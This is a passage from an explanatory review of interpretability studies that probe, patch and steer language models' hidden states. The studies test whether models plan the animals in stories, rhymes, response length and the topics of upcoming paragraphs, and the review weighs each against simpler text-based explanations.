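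- **Breaking a required format:** it was easier to predict whether a model would keep to three bullet points than whether it would produce a correctly structured data file. For the data file, the probes made confident predictions on over 8 percent of prompts in two datasets and on none in the third.
- **Low confidence:** the probes typically committed themselves on only about 4 percent of questions.

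An early warning system needs only a reliable forecast, so it can be useful even if the model hasn't planned anything. The results are weaker as evidence of planning. When a model classifies a film review as positive or negative, its answer depends almost entirely on the review. A separate program given only the review would often predict the model's answer, because both would usually be right. Similarly, a request for help with a crime is likely to lead to a refusal no matter who receives it.

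On one set of multiple-choice questions, Ashok and May traced how their probes' predictions improved as the model read the prompt. Probes on the first quarter of the question did hardly better than chance, and accuracy jumped at the final tokens. This fits the idea that a model settles on its answer just before it starts to write, but it could also be because a choice between options can't be predicted before the options have been read.

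Correctness is the least secure of Dong and colleagues' six features, because Ashok and May largely failed to predict it and the difference is still unexplained. When Ashok and May tried to predict whether an answer to a multiple-choice question would be wrong, their results were close to random. They suggest that a model's hidden states can't reveal an error that the model has no means of detecting. Dong and colleagues used more flexible probes, searched over layers, and included states from partway through the answer, and any of these might account for the different result.

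### Replacing the state at the end of the prompt

Hanna and Ameisen tested the animal result more directly. They first reproduced it, using 1,000 opening sentences from TinyStories and the same instruction to add one sentence with a new animal. Keeping only the four most common animals usually left them with at least 600 examples. They took every hidden state from the last token of the prompt, which avoids the problem of using states from partway through a reply.

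On Llama-3-8B, the probe reached an F1 of 0.6 to 0.7 at every layer except the first, so information about the animal is present at the end of the prompt. Among the Qwen3 models, the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions came close to 0.6, while the others, including the 14-billion one, stayed below 0.5. This doesn't fit the steady improvement with size that Dong and colleagues found within model families, but with a test set of perhaps 120 stories, the mismatch could be due to chance.

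They then used patching to test whether the models used this information. One of their openings was "Mia and Dad were busy polishing their car", and the continuation was "As they worked, a small, curious fox darted into the garage, tail wagging playfully." Suppose another opening had led to a rabbit. Hanna and Ameisen would run the car prompt again, but replace the hidden state of its last token at every layer with the one from the rabbit prompt. The model's first new token would then be the one it had written for the rabbit story, and any later token that attended to the end of the prompt would receive information from the rabbit prompt's state. If that state determined the animal, the new continuation should mention a rabbit instead of a fox.

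This rarely happened. In every model, the other prompt's animal appeared in fewer than 10 percent of cases, and the animal changed at all in fewer than 30 percent. The effect was somewhat larger in Llama-3-8B than in the rest. Some of the successes may be coincidences, because the other prompt's animal was always one of only four common ones, and a different first word can by itself change how a sentence continues.

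The cases in which nothing changed are more informative than the failures to produce a rabbit. The patch removed the car prompt's own state from the end of the prompt, including any information it held about a fox. The model still wrote the original animal in more than 70 percent of cases, so for most stories the information that the probe detected was not necessary for the choice of animal.

A defender of planning can reply that the patch altered only one position. The states of the earlier tokens, which include the opening sentence and the instruction, stayed the same, and the model can access them through attention at every new word. The model might have selected a fox by the time it processed "animal character" and stored the choice there. The state at the end of the prompt would then hold a redundant copy. Hanna and Ameisen allow that several features may contribute to the choice of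 animal, in which case an experiment would have to change all of them to have a strong effect.

The reply is right that the experiment does not rule out a plan elsewhere in the prompt. It shows only that the prompt-end state does not determine the choice of animal by itself. But the results fit equally well with a model that had chosen nothing when it began and settled on a fox only after writing "a small, curious" in a story about a garage. Patching the earlier tokens as well would not easily resolve the question, because those tokens also contain information about the story. If researchers replaced enough of them, the model would be continuing the other story, in which a rabbit is the natural choice.

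Hanna and Ameisen have a second reason to doubt that the models plan the animal. Their backward condition requires the earlier words to prepare for the planned one, but many animals can be small and curious, so the words before "fox" do not prepare for it. This argument is less persuasive here than the patching, since the same condition could also rule out the passer-by's church as a case of planning.

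### A similar result with rhymes

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found the same gap between what a probe can detect and what a model uses. They gave 14 models the first line of a rhyming couplet, such as one ending in "fright", and looked for information about the rhyme at the line break. A rhyme is much smaller than a response, but the task has an advantage over the animal stories because the earlier word the model needs is obvious.

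In the larger models, probes could predict the coming rhyme better from the line break than from the words just after it. Ma and Rui then patched the state at the line break, at all layers, with the state from a couplet that had a different rhyme. The second line switched to the new rhyme 67 percent of the time in Gemma-3-27B, compared with 0 to 7 percent in the other 13 models. One of them, Llama-3.1-70B, is more than twice the size of Gemma-3-27B, so scale alone doesn't explain the difference. Steering has given more positive results. *What's the Plan?* (2026) describes using it to change both rhymes and answers such as "whale", but steering is weaker evidence of planning than patching.

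Patching the last word of the first line worked much better, redirecting the rhyme in 37 to 90 percent of cases in every model except the two smallest Qwen3 models. Most of the models used "fright" itself to produce the rhyme and made little use of the information at the line break. This makes the reply on behalf of the animal stories more plausible, since a model can evidently have a decodable copy in one place and depend on another. It doesn't make a plan more likely, because "fright" was in the prompt and a model can use it near the end of the line without having planned "night" at the start.

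## Response length: predicting it and tracking it

Length is the easiest property of a reply to measure. A company running a chatbot handles many requests at once, and if it knew which replies would be short, it could reserve memory more efficiently and serve those requests first. Much of the research on predicting length therefore comes from engineers, who can use any forecast that works. Whether a forecast supports a claim about planning also depends on what the forecast is based on.

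Dong and colleagues' length scores mixed states from the end of the prompt with states from partway through the reply. Merzouk and colleagues keep the two apart. They predict the number of tokens remaining. If a reply will have *T* tokens and the model has written *t* of them, this number is

*r*ₜ = *T* − *t*

The study compares three ways of predicting how many tokens remain in a reply. The constant uses the median number remaining across the training replies as its prediction at every token. The countdown uses a linear probe once, at the end of the prompt, to estimate the total length, then subtracts 1 for each token the model writes. The per-token probe makes a new estimate from the hidden states at every token. It isn't given the token's position, and its estimate can go up as well as down.

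Their illustration is a four-token answer to the question "How old is the son?"

| | 1st token | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Average miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True number remaining | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | |
| Constant | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 5.5 |
| Countdown | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5.0 |
| Per-token probe | 6 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1.0 |

The countdown is 5 too high throughout. The per-token probe's estimate rises from 3 to 4 when it should fall, but it is still much closer overall.

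### Estimates at the end of the prompt

The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Mistral-7B. The tasks were grade-school maths (GSM8K), competition maths (MATH), multiple-choice questions with reasoning (MMLU-Pro), long reasoning problems (OpenThoughts), trivia questions (TriviaQA), and counting up or down. The table gives the average error in tokens for Llama-3.1-8B after it had read the prompt but before it had written anything.

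| Task | Constant | Prompt-end probe |
|---|---|---|
| Counting up | 150.2 | 29.7 |
| Counting down | 150.2 | 5.3 |
| GSM8K | 58.7 | 42.3 |
| MATH | 166.3 | 115.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 204.2 | 117.2 |
| OpenThoughts | 212.2 | 141.7 |
| TriviaQA | 57.9 | 44.2 |

The probe predicted response length more accurately than a constant guess in all 20 combinations of model and task tested. On the natural-language tasks, its error was between 57 and 88 percent of the constant's. The hidden state at the end of the prompt therefore contains information about response length, but the probe's estimates are rough.

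The counting results look much better than the rest, but they are the least informative because the prompt fixes the length. The training and test sets also each contain one reply for every number from 0 to 300. Both sets use the same prompts and therefore have the same prompt-end states, so the probe was trained on every state it was tested on. Its predictions were still off by 29.7 tokens when the model counted up, although those prompts contain the same numbers. A probe can evidently miss information that the model readily uses.

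### What the wording of the prompt gives away

To find out how much of a reply's length follows from the wording of the prompt, Merzouk and colleagues trained a predictor that never saw Llama's hidden states. It used the length of the prompt and a count of the words in it, with more weight on rarer words. On GSM8K its error was 50.5 tokens. The improvements over the constant are

surface features: 58.7 − 50.5 = 8.2 tokens

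prompt-end probe: 58.7 − 42.3 = 16.4 tokens

A program that counts words can therefore achieve half of the probe's gain. Prompt length alone gave an error of 52.4 tokens and the words alone gave 52.0, so the two mostly provide the same information.

The other 8.2 tokens shouldn't be credited to a plan, because a better analysis of the prompt could presumably recover more than a word count does. A word count ignores word order, so it can't distinguish a problem that asks for the price of one shirt from one that asks for the change left after buying three.

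Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of predicting reply length in *Robust Length Prediction*, though they were interested in efficiency rather than planning. They used replies from Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B to maths, coding, long-text and chat prompts. One predictor was a separate model trained to predict length from the prompt. Another, a version of an existing method called TRAIL, used the hidden states of the model that would write the reply. The errors, averaged over the four kinds of prompt, were as follows.

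| Predictor | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 131.8 | 94.7 |
| Separate model | 89.2 | 64.5 |
| Hidden states of the answering model | 64.2 | 49.1 |

The separate model achieved 63 percent of the hidden-state predictor's improvement for Qwen and 66 percent for Llama. On maths problems with Llama, the two performed almost equally well, at 24.4 and 24.5 tokens. On coding problems the separate model did worse than the constant, so it is not the best possible way to predict length from a prompt.

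The hidden states have an advantage, but some or all of it may come from a better understanding of the question. A 7-billion-parameter model extracts much from a prompt that a simpler predictor misses. The swap suggested for the animal stories, predicting one model's replies from another model's hidden states, would help show whether the advantage has any other source.

### What chance leaves open

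The other control concerns the best score that any predictor could achieve. The average gap of 34.8 tokens that Merzouk and colleagues found between one of Llama's replies to a GSM8K question and the median of the other nine comes from random sampling, so a probe of the prompt-end state can't remove it. The range in which a probe can improve on the constant is only

58.7 − 34.8 = 23.9 tokens

The probe's gain of 16.4 tokens is 69 percent of that range, and the 8.2 tokens from surface features are 34 percent.

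These percentages are slightly too high because the median of nine replies is only a rough estimate, which makes the spread look larger than it is. Including all ten replies makes the spread look too small, at 30.0 tokens, because each reply shifts the median towards itself. The range is then 28.7 tokens and the probe's share falls to 57 percent. On either calculation, random sampling causes most of the 42.3-token error, and the probe's shortcomings cause only a minor part.

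Wang and colleagues found a similar spread in other kinds of writing by sampling 16 replies to each prompt. Across eight combinations of model and task, replies typically differed from the median length for their prompt by 11.5 to 18.2 percent. The distributions are also lopsided. In six examples, the longest reply was about two to four times the median. A probe trained on a single reply per prompt therefore has some outliers among its training labels. Training on the median of the 16 replies instead reduced the average error for Qwen from 64.2 tokens to 60.7, and training on their whole distribution reduced it to 56.8. Some of the error that seems to come from missing information in the hidden states is therefore probably due to noise in the labels.

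Their errors aren't directly comparable with those for GSM8K above, because they measure distance from the median length of 16 replies rather than from the length of one reply. A perfect predictor would score close to 0 on this measure, instead of about 35. On chat prompts, their best predictor missed the median by 114 tokens for Qwen and 93 for Llama, about twice the typical spread of the replies, so chance isn't the main cause of the error. Either the prompt-end state contains less information about reply length in ordinary conversation, or the predictor can't extract it.

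If the same hidden state can lead to a reply of 200 tokens or one of 260, the model can't have planned an exact length at that point. At most, the state could contain something like "a few short steps", from which a probe can estimate a typical length.

### Length so far and length remaining

During a reply, the per-token probe can use the tokens already generated. It did better than the countdown in 14 of the 20 combinations. For Llama on GSM8K, its average error over all tokens was 36.6, compared with 44.0 for the countdown and 70.2 for the constant. For Llama on MMLU-Pro and OpenThoughts, the countdown was slightly better. The countdown has the advantage of using the exact number of tokens written so far, which the per-token probe must estimate.

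This suggests that hidden states during the reply contain information about length that the initial estimate lacked. But the comparison slightly favours the per-token probe, which can learn from every token of a training reply, while the countdown's probe learns from only one example per reply. Someone reading the solution as it appeared could also revise her estimate, especially on reaching "so the total is". To show that the hidden states offer more than the text does, researchers would need to compare the probe with a predictor that reads only the text of the prompt and the reply so far. Merzouk and colleagues have no such control for this part of the study.

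The probe's success also doesn't establish that the model represents the number of tokens remaining. That number is the total length minus the length so far, and a linear probe can do the subtraction itself. If one direction in the hidden states tracks the expected total and another tracks the number of tokens written, the probe can weight them 1 and −1 to get the number remaining, even if the model never combines them.

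Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested separately for a running count of length and an estimate of the total in *LARFT*, which presents a method for training models to follow length requests. To see what the training changed, they trained linear probes on 100 prompts that asked Qwen2.5-7B for between 128 and 512 words. At the first token of the reply, the probes' predictions had almost no correlation with the reply's final length in the early layers, but the correlation rose sharply around layer 10 of 28. At the last token, when the reply was complete, the correlation was already high at layer 2. A running count seems to be available in the earliest layers, while an estimate of the total takes more processing.

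The later of these two layers may simply be where the model has finished interpreting the request. Zhang and colleagues trained the probe on each reply's actual length so that it would not just learn the length requested in the prompt, but the two lengths are closely related. Models trained with LARFT had the highest correlations at the first token, but they had also become much better at following length instructions. On a benchmark of length requests, Qwen2.5-7B's average deviation from the requested length fell from 31 to 11 percent. That improvement alone would have raised the correlation for a probe that only detected the requested length. The same problem affects the evidence from DiffusionGemma, which settles the length of its response before the words. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, the length estimate after one step closely tracked the final length across prompts that asked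 for more or fewer sentences.

Another of their experiments separates measuring length from controlling it. They first trained models only to count the words in finished text. This training alone made little difference to how well the models followed length requests. One score went from 46.0 to 46.8 for Qwen2.5-3B and from 40.9 to 40.7 for Llama-3.2-3B. When they then rewarded models for producing the right length, those that had practiced counting scored 3.9 points higher on average than those that hadn't.

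More complex predictors have achieved lower errors. In *When Will the Tokens End?*, Piotrowski, Bystroński and colleagues (2025) used a small neural network that treats the states at layers 8 to 15 as connected points in a graph. On replies to 1,000 general instructions, its average error was 9.5 tokens for Gemma-7B, 13.6 for Mistral-7B and 25.4 for Llama-3-8B. These errors look far better than those of Merzouk and colleagues, but most of the replies had no more than 150 tokens. Without a constant prediction for comparison, it is impossible to tell how good an error of 9.5 is. Piotrowski and colleagues also don't explain how they divided the data. If tokens from one reply ended up in both the training and the test set, the network could have recognised the reply.

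The relative errors that Piotrowski and colleagues report are harder to accept. For Gemma, they report an average error of 0.48 percent of the number of tokens remaining. Since the average error was 9.5 tokens, about 2,000 tokens would have to remain, but most replies were a small fraction of that length. They also found that errors shrink towards the end of a reply, and conclude that the hidden states become more informative. That may be true, but the errors could also shrink because fewer tokens remain.

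### Probes on unfamiliar tasks

A probe that has found a general estimate of length should work on tasks it wasn't trained on. Merzouk and colleagues trained per-token probes on one task and tested them on the others, using the new task's median as the baseline. This baseline is demanding because a probe trained on trivia can't learn how long competition maths solutions usually are.

Probes trained on natural-language tasks beat the standard in 29 of 44 tests. Probes trained on counting beat it in only 2 of 28, both times when a probe trained on counting up was tested on counting down.

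The failure of the counting probes confirms the suspicion that counting is a poor example of planning. In a countdown, the number the model has just written shows how much is left, so a probe can be very accurate by detecting that number, without detecting anything that tracks length in general.

The natural-language probes must rely on something less specific, but they transfer unevenly. For Olmo, the GSM8K probe beat the standard on all six other tasks. For Llama, it beat the standard on one of four, and only by about 5 percent. The probes could be detecting an estimate of length, or signs that a reply is nearing its end, such as a concluding sentence. Those signs would appear in many tasks but not in a list of numbers.

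### The jump at "Wait"

A countdown can only decrease, so an upward revision would be good evidence that something in the model responds to a change of course. Merzouk and colleagues looked for this in replies where a model abandons a solution and starts again. Their main models rarely do this on GSM8K, so they used Qwen3-4B.

In one example, the model had just given somebody's age as 25 years old. At "old", the per-token probe estimated that 7 tokens remained, which was reasonable, since the solution looked finished. The estimate rose to 71 over the next two tokens, a punctuation mark and a paragraph break. Then the model wrote "Wait", and the estimate jumped to 277, when 802 tokens actually remained.

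Across 55 cases, the estimate rose by an average of 73 tokens at "Wait", and it rose in 95 percent of them. At 100 comparison tokens per case, taken from similar positions in replies with similar average errors, the estimate fell by an average of 0.7 tokens, close to the true decrease of 1 token. Of the 7,938 different tokens in these replies, "Wait" had the largest average rise.

The effect is large, but its meaning is uncertain. In the training data, "Wait" usually comes before a long stretch of further work, so the probe may have learned to add about 70 tokens whenever it detects that word. Matching the comparison tokens by position doesn't rule this out. A useful test would be to try replies where "Wait" doesn't signal a correction, such as "Wait time: 20 minutes". If the estimate jumped there too, the probe would be responding to the word itself.

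In the example, most of the rise came at the word "Wait" itself. If the model had been preparing to start again before it wrote "Wait", much of the rise would probably have come earlier. The model may have been close to ending the reply until the software happened to draw that word. The estimates were also poor in absolute terms, since 53 of the 55 cases came from the quarter of replies with the largest errors.

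### Making replies longer or shorter

In their steering experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, Merzouk and colleagues varied the strength of the added direction while the model answered all 1,319 GSM8K test questions. These are the results at layer 24.

| Strength | −12 | −8 | −4 | 0 | +4 | +8 | +12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 111 | 155 | 213 | 227 | 240 | 283 | 741 |
| Replies cut off at 1,024 tokens | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 58% |

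At steering strengths between −8 and +8, response length changes smoothly and the unsteered model still assigns the text fairly high probability, though the researchers didn't check whether the answers were correct. Earlier layers give different results. At layer 8, a strength of +4 makes replies shorter, and at layer 16 the same strength makes two-thirds of them reach the cutoff. The researchers chose layer 24 and the range from −8 to +8 after seeing these results. They also didn't try random directions of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the effect is specific to the probe's direction.

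Even a perfectly specific effect would not settle whether Llama estimates the length of its reply, because the experiment changes the hidden states at every token. A program that ends its text with a fixed chance of 1 in 227 at each token would write 227 tokens on average. Reducing the chance to 1 in 283 would raise the average to 283, although the program has no estimate of length. Steering could work on Llama in the same way, by making the end of the reply slightly more or less likely at each token.

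Models that write out their reasoning before answering seem to encode the length of that reasoning in advance. In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied several such models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Using problems from MATH, they trained linear probes to predict the number of reasoning tokens from the hidden state just before the reasoning began. The predicted and actual numbers had correlations above 0.8.

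They then computed a direction by subtracting the average state for the easiest problems from the average for harder ones. Adding this direction made the reasoning longer, and subtracting it made the reasoning shorter, while the final answer stayed about the same length. Subtracting it also raised the next-token score of the marker that ends the reasoning, and adding it lowered that score. The effect on this marker was much larger than on randomly selected tokens.

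Sheng and colleagues conclude that the models plan the amount of reasoning in advance, but their evidence fits a simpler account at least as well. The direction comes from a contrast in difficulty, so it may represent how hard the problem seems. A model that treats a problem as hard would be slower to stop reasoning, even without a target length. This also explains the high correlations, because MATH problems span five difficulty levels and harder ones take longer to solve. A comparison with a predictor given only the difficulty level would show how much the hidden states add to the prediction.

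A more direct test would be to take the hidden state at the end of the prompt for a problem with a long solution and patch it into a run on a problem with a short solution. Hanna and Ameisen's version of this experiment mostly failed for animals, but it might work for length, which could depend on a general impression of difficulty.

### Long replies and larger models

Merzouk and colleagues capped replies at 1,024 tokens and kept only those that finished within the limit. For Llama, this removed fewer than 1 percent of replies on GSM8K, but about 15 percent on MATH and between 31 and 37.5 percent on OpenThoughts. The results for those tasks therefore apply only to the shorter replies and can't show whether a probe would detect that a reply will be exceptionally long.

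For much longer text, the best evidence comes from Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*. They divided written reasoning into ten equal parts and trained linear probes to identify which part a token came from. On reasoning of up to 16,000 tokens, their best probe for Qwen3-4B was right 35.9 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. On longer reasoning, which they had excluded from training, its accuracy fell to 21.2 percent.

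One would expect a fall like this if the probe relied partly on position. When no training example exceeds 16,000 tokens, a token at position 15,000 must be near the end of its text, but in a text of 30,000 tokens it is only halfway through. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues warn that the labels may partly reflect position and typical length instead of real progress towards a solution. Adding hidden states from the question didn't improve the probes, so these results give little sign that an estimate made at the start helps later.

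They also trained models to report their progress as a percentage at intervals during their reasoning. The best version of Qwen3-4B was wrong by an average of 16 percentage points on maths problems, better than estimates based only on position and typical length. These models had received feedback, unlike those that Dong and colleagues asked to predict their own length. A model can learn to report its progress to some extent, but this doesn't show that it was tracking its progress before training.

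The results do not seem to be limited to very small models. Merzouk and colleagues repeated their GSM8K analysis once on Qwen3-32B and again found information about length, and Sheng and colleagues included QwQ-32B among the models they tested. The comparison can't show whether the information becomes more precise with size, because it involves different model families. None of these studies includes a model above 32 billion parameters.

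## Decoding the topic and outline of upcoming text

Pochinkov and colleagues developed two methods, called ParaScopes, to find out how much of the next paragraph's content, not just its length, is already present in hidden states. Both methods guess the whole next paragraph from the hidden states at a single token, the paragraph break, where the model has finished one paragraph and written none of the next.

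### Copying a state into an empty context

The simpler method comes from an earlier experiment, described in *Extracting Paragraphs from LLM Token Activations* (2024). Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues prompted Google's Gemma-2-9B to write about one topic and then another, and saved each layer's hidden state at the break between the two paragraphs. Then they gave the model a prompt that contained only a paragraph break, replaced the states at that break with the saved ones, and let the model write. The patched run has no content of its own, so anything specific in the new text has to come from the copied states.

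They compared the new text with the original using an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure for two lists *a* and *b* is cosine similarity:

(*a* · *b*) ÷ (length of *a* × length of *b*)

The cosine similarity of the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) is (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96, and that of (3, 4) and (4, −3) is 0. Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity. Over 1,000 texts, the average distance from the original paragraph was 0.973 when the model started from an unaltered blank prompt and 0.214 when it started from the copied states.

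Much of this improvement may come from the first word. The copied states include the one from the last layer, which determines the probabilities for the next token. If the original paragraph began with "Renewable", the new one probably will too, and a model can easily continue from there. Adding the first token of the real paragraph to the blank prompt reduced the distance to 0.616. Adding the first two reduced it to 0.303, which closed 88 percent of the gap between the blank prompt and the copied states.

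In informal trials with more complex topics, the copies often matched only part of the original topic. When the original paragraph was about recent findings in astrophysics, all three copies began with the word "Recent" but were about artificial intelligence.

A later test suggests that the first token is only part of the explanation. Pochinkov and colleagues took two prompts that asked for a paragraph on cleaning a house, followed by one on either kidney disease or monster trucks. They combined the lower layers' states from one paragraph break with the upper layers' states from the other. The topic of the new text depended most on layers 25 to 35 of 42, and less on the final layer, which sets the first token. The middle layers can affect the text only if later tokens attend to them, so some of the topic information must have come from those layers. The test used only one pair of topics.

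### Translating a state into a paragraph

The second ParaScope relies on SONAR, a pair of programs developed for machine translation. The encoder compresses a passage into 1,024 numbers, and the decoder turns those numbers back into nearly the same passage. Pochinkov and colleagues used it as follows:

1. They had Llama-3.2-3B write up to a million texts, and split them into paragraphs.
2. They encoded each paragraph with SONAR.
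3. At the break before each paragraph, they recorded what the attention and feedforward steps in the last 12 of the model's 28 layers had added to the residual stream.
4. Using 100,000 examples, they trained a linear map to predict the paragraph's 1,024 numbers from these records.
5. For a new break, they applied the map and had SONAR decode the result into words.

They also tested the copying method on the same model, letting it write up to 128 tokens from each copied state. Unlike the trained map, copying involves no training, so it can't learn which topics tend to go together in the data.

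As in the 2024 experiment, they compared both methods with a blank prompt that includes the start of the real paragraph, this time its first 1, 5 or 10 tokens. How much these tokens reveal varies. In an example from Pochinkov and colleagues' earlier account of the project, the paragraph is a bold heading, "Simple Recipe for an Organic One-Pot Pumpkin Soup". The first token is only the asterisks that mark bold type, and the first five give "Simple Recipe for an", which doesn't reveal that the recipe is for soup. To set an upper limit, they had the model write the paragraph again with all the preceding text available.

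The average similarity to the real paragraph was 0.20 with a blank start and 0.50 with five tokens revealed. The table compares the two ParaScopes with regeneration. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini judged subject and detail. History and archaeology, for example, count as related subjects. Moderate detail means shared details with some supporting facts.

| | Copied state | Trained map | Regeneration |
|---|---|---|---|
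| Average similarity | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Related subject or closer | 43% | 76% | 99% |
| At least moderate detail | 15% | 3% | 79% |

The trained map finds the subject much more often than the copying method does, and more often than revealing ten tokens does (51 percent). But it almost never recovers details. The copying method recovers details about as often as revealing five tokens does (17 percent), although it misses the subject more than half the time.

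In one of their examples, the real paragraph described a 2015 poetry conference in Toronto. The trained map's text described a poetry conference in Cologne in 2019, while the copying method's text described a conference but left blanks for the year, the place and even the field. The state evidently contained "report on a conference", and the map also recovered the topic of poetry from it. Cologne must have come from the map or from SONAR's decoder, which has to fill in some city. This illustrates Pochinkov and colleagues' first caution, that a decoder may supply content the model hasn't planned, a problem that is harder to notice when the content happens to be right.

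Pochinkov and colleagues summarise their results as equivalent to five or more tokens of future context. This figure measures how much information they recovered, not how far ahead that information applies. The state at the break need not contain the next five tokens, and what it does contain may apply to the whole paragraph. For example, knowing that the upcoming text is poetry helps predict both its fifth word and its hundredth.

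### What the earlier text already reveals

None of these comparisons tests how well the preceding paragraphs alone predict the subject of the next one. The blank prompt and the versions with a few revealed tokens don't include the earlier text, and regeneration includes it but also uses the whole model. The next paragraph of an article about migraines will most likely be about migraines, so the map could score well on subject by detecting what the article has been about so far.

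Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, made the missing comparison for stories. They gave four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters the same prompt, "Write a long story", and collected 500 stories from each. Because the prompt was always the same, it couldn't be used to predict how one story would differ from another. A language model then marked the main events, about 12 per story, and labelled each by whether it changed a character's thoughts or feelings, a relationship, the outside world, or more than one of these.

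At the end of each event, linear probes on the hidden states predicted the labels of later events. Jung and colleagues trained similar predictors on embeddings of the story up to that point instead of hidden states. One of the two main predictors used a single embedding of the whole text so far, and the other averaged separate embeddings of its parts. The table gives average precision for the next event, which rises as a predictor ranks events with a label above events without it, up to a perfect score of 1.

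| Model | Constant guess | Better of the two main text predictors | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

The better of these two text predictors achieved 57 to 81 percent of the probes' improvement over a constant guess. For every model except Gemma, another predictor, which used only the most recent part of the story, did better than both but still worse than the hidden-state probes. The probes' remaining advantage is better evidence of lookahead than anything in the ParaScopes results, because the next event began an average of 344 characters later, or roughly 60 words. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that a better text predictor could shrink this advantage.

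For the second event and beyond, the probes no longer reliably beat both of the main text predictors, although in every model they still beat a constant guess at least four events ahead. A reader who knows that two sisters have quarrelled can also guess that their relationship will change at some point. Jung and colleagues suggest that the hidden states reflect broad constraints on later events, such as unresolved conflicts, together with more specific information about the next event.

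Decoding an event also didn't guarantee control over it. Steering OLMo along the probe's direction for relationship events raised their share by 17 percentage points, and steering in the opposite direction lowered it by 24. In Gemma, whose probes scored highest, strong steering in either direction lowered the share and often ruined the text.

### Outlines at the end of the prompt

To test whether the model plans the whole document, Pochinkov and colleagues trained a linear map on its hidden states at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything. A larger Llama model summarised each finished text as an outline of at most five main points, SONAR encoded the outline, and the map learned to predict that encoding.

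The decoded outlines matched the real subject at least moderately in 54 percent of cases. Only 24 percent shared even minimal detail, compared with 57 percent for single paragraphs. The scoring also covered the key points and their order, but Pochinkov and colleagues describe the results as relatively weak for everything except the general subject. For a text about *Homo floresiensis*, an extinct human species about three and a half feet tall, the decoded outline began with the discovery of "small-scale dinosaurs". For one about student loans, it began with "1st Grade School Expenditure" and ended by repeating "Increased Expenditure" over and over.

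Even the 54 percent is poor evidence of a plan, because the prompts specified a title and a list of topics, so someone who had read only the prompt could name the subject nearly every time. The result is also weak evidence against a plan. Llama's prompt was about *Homo floresiensis*, as was the text it was about to write, yet the map's output was about dinosaurs. If the map can't recover a subject that the model must have represented in some form, its failure to recover the order of five points is little evidence about whether the model had planned an order. This fits Pochinkov and colleagues' second caution, that content may be present even when a method can't decode it. SONAR may be part of the problem, since it was designed for sentences and an outline is a list of fragments.

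They still think such a small model probably doesn't plan whole documents, partly because of an experiment on when the next topic appears.

### Before and after the paragraph break

If a model prepared its next paragraph well in advance, a decoder might find signs of it before the current one ended. Pochinkov and colleagues tested this by applying the copying method to tokens up to ten places before and after the paragraph break. They used 20 pairs of topics, and the model had to write about each topic without naming it, so that the first word of a paragraph wouldn't reveal the topic. They chose Gemma-2-9B partly because the smaller Llama struggled with this task.

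States copied from before the break produced text with an average similarity of 0.12 to the second paragraph. The similarity was 0.48 for states copied at the break and 0.65 for those copied after it. In one text that moved from blockchain to ancient Mayan architecture, the states from before the break almost never produced text about architecture. Pochinkov and colleagues conclude that the model forms or refines its plan "just in time", when it processes the break.

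The prompt had already given both topics, so the model could access information about the second one through attention. The experiment shows only that the copying method couldn't recover this information from the states at the last words of the first paragraph. The method is badly suited to finding it there, because a state from the middle of a sentence about blockchain makes the model continue that sentence. Similarly, the passer-by in the museum example may know that a bridge comes next, but if someone stops her after "as far as the" and asks her to go on, she will say "church". A map trained to predict the following paragraph from mid-paragraph states would be a fairer test.

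A second experiment gives some support to the idea that the break itself prompts the model to retrieve the next topic. Pochinkov and colleagues replaced a token near the end of the first paragraph with a paragraph break and copied the hidden state at that position. When the inserted break came five tokens before the real one, the similarity to the second paragraph was 0.45, compared with 0.12 for ordinary tokens before the break. When it came five tokens after, the similarity was 0.31. The effect varied widely from token to token, and they conclude that a break causes the model to form a plan in some cases but not in general. The measurements are also rough. Replacing the real break with a break changes nothing, so the similarity should have matched the 0.48 from the first experiment, but it was 0.62.

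There is fairly good evidence that the hidden state at a paragraph break contains the gist of the next paragraph, although some of that gist comes from the prompt and the earlier text. There is little sign that it contains the rest of the document. In his earlier account, Pochinkov called the evidence for explicit planning in the 3-billion-parameter Llama weak. He thought the results fitted better with "implicit steering", in which a model follows well-learned patterns from one step to the next without representing where the text will end up. Psycholinguists have also looked for planning at boundaries in human speech, where they can measure pauses.

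### Why exact words fade

Decoding the exact words of upcoming text is much harder than decoding its topic. An early study, *Future Lens* (2023), looked for later tokens in single hidden states of GPT-J-6B, but tested no more than four tokens ahead. Ma and Rui tested longer distances as a control for their work on rhyme. They had three large models continue 1,200 passages of ordinary text and trained linear probes to predict the token at various distances. Accuracy fell steadily with distance. At eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better at any layer than a predictor based only on how common each token was.

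The models used greedy decoding, so random sampling can't explain this, but each continuation still depended on a series of close decisions. Suppose three tokens are plausible at each step. Over eight steps that gives 3⁸ = 6,561 possible continuations, and a hidden state would have to encode which token narrowly scores highest at every step for a probe to predict the eighth. An extra word also shifts the position of every word after it. If the model writes "the old brick building" instead of "the brick building", a probe that predicted "building" as the third word is wrong, even though the word appears one place later.

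Nearly all of those 6,561 continuations would be about the same topic. A topic stays the same when words change or move, and it affects many words in a paragraph, so a decoder has many chances to be roughly right. The topic also helps predict the next token, so a state that contained only what was useful for that prediction would still contain "museum". Jung and colleagues note that, in their own results, information about the future may be in a hidden state because it helps with the current prediction. Exact later words have no such immediate use, and the model can work them out when it reaches them.

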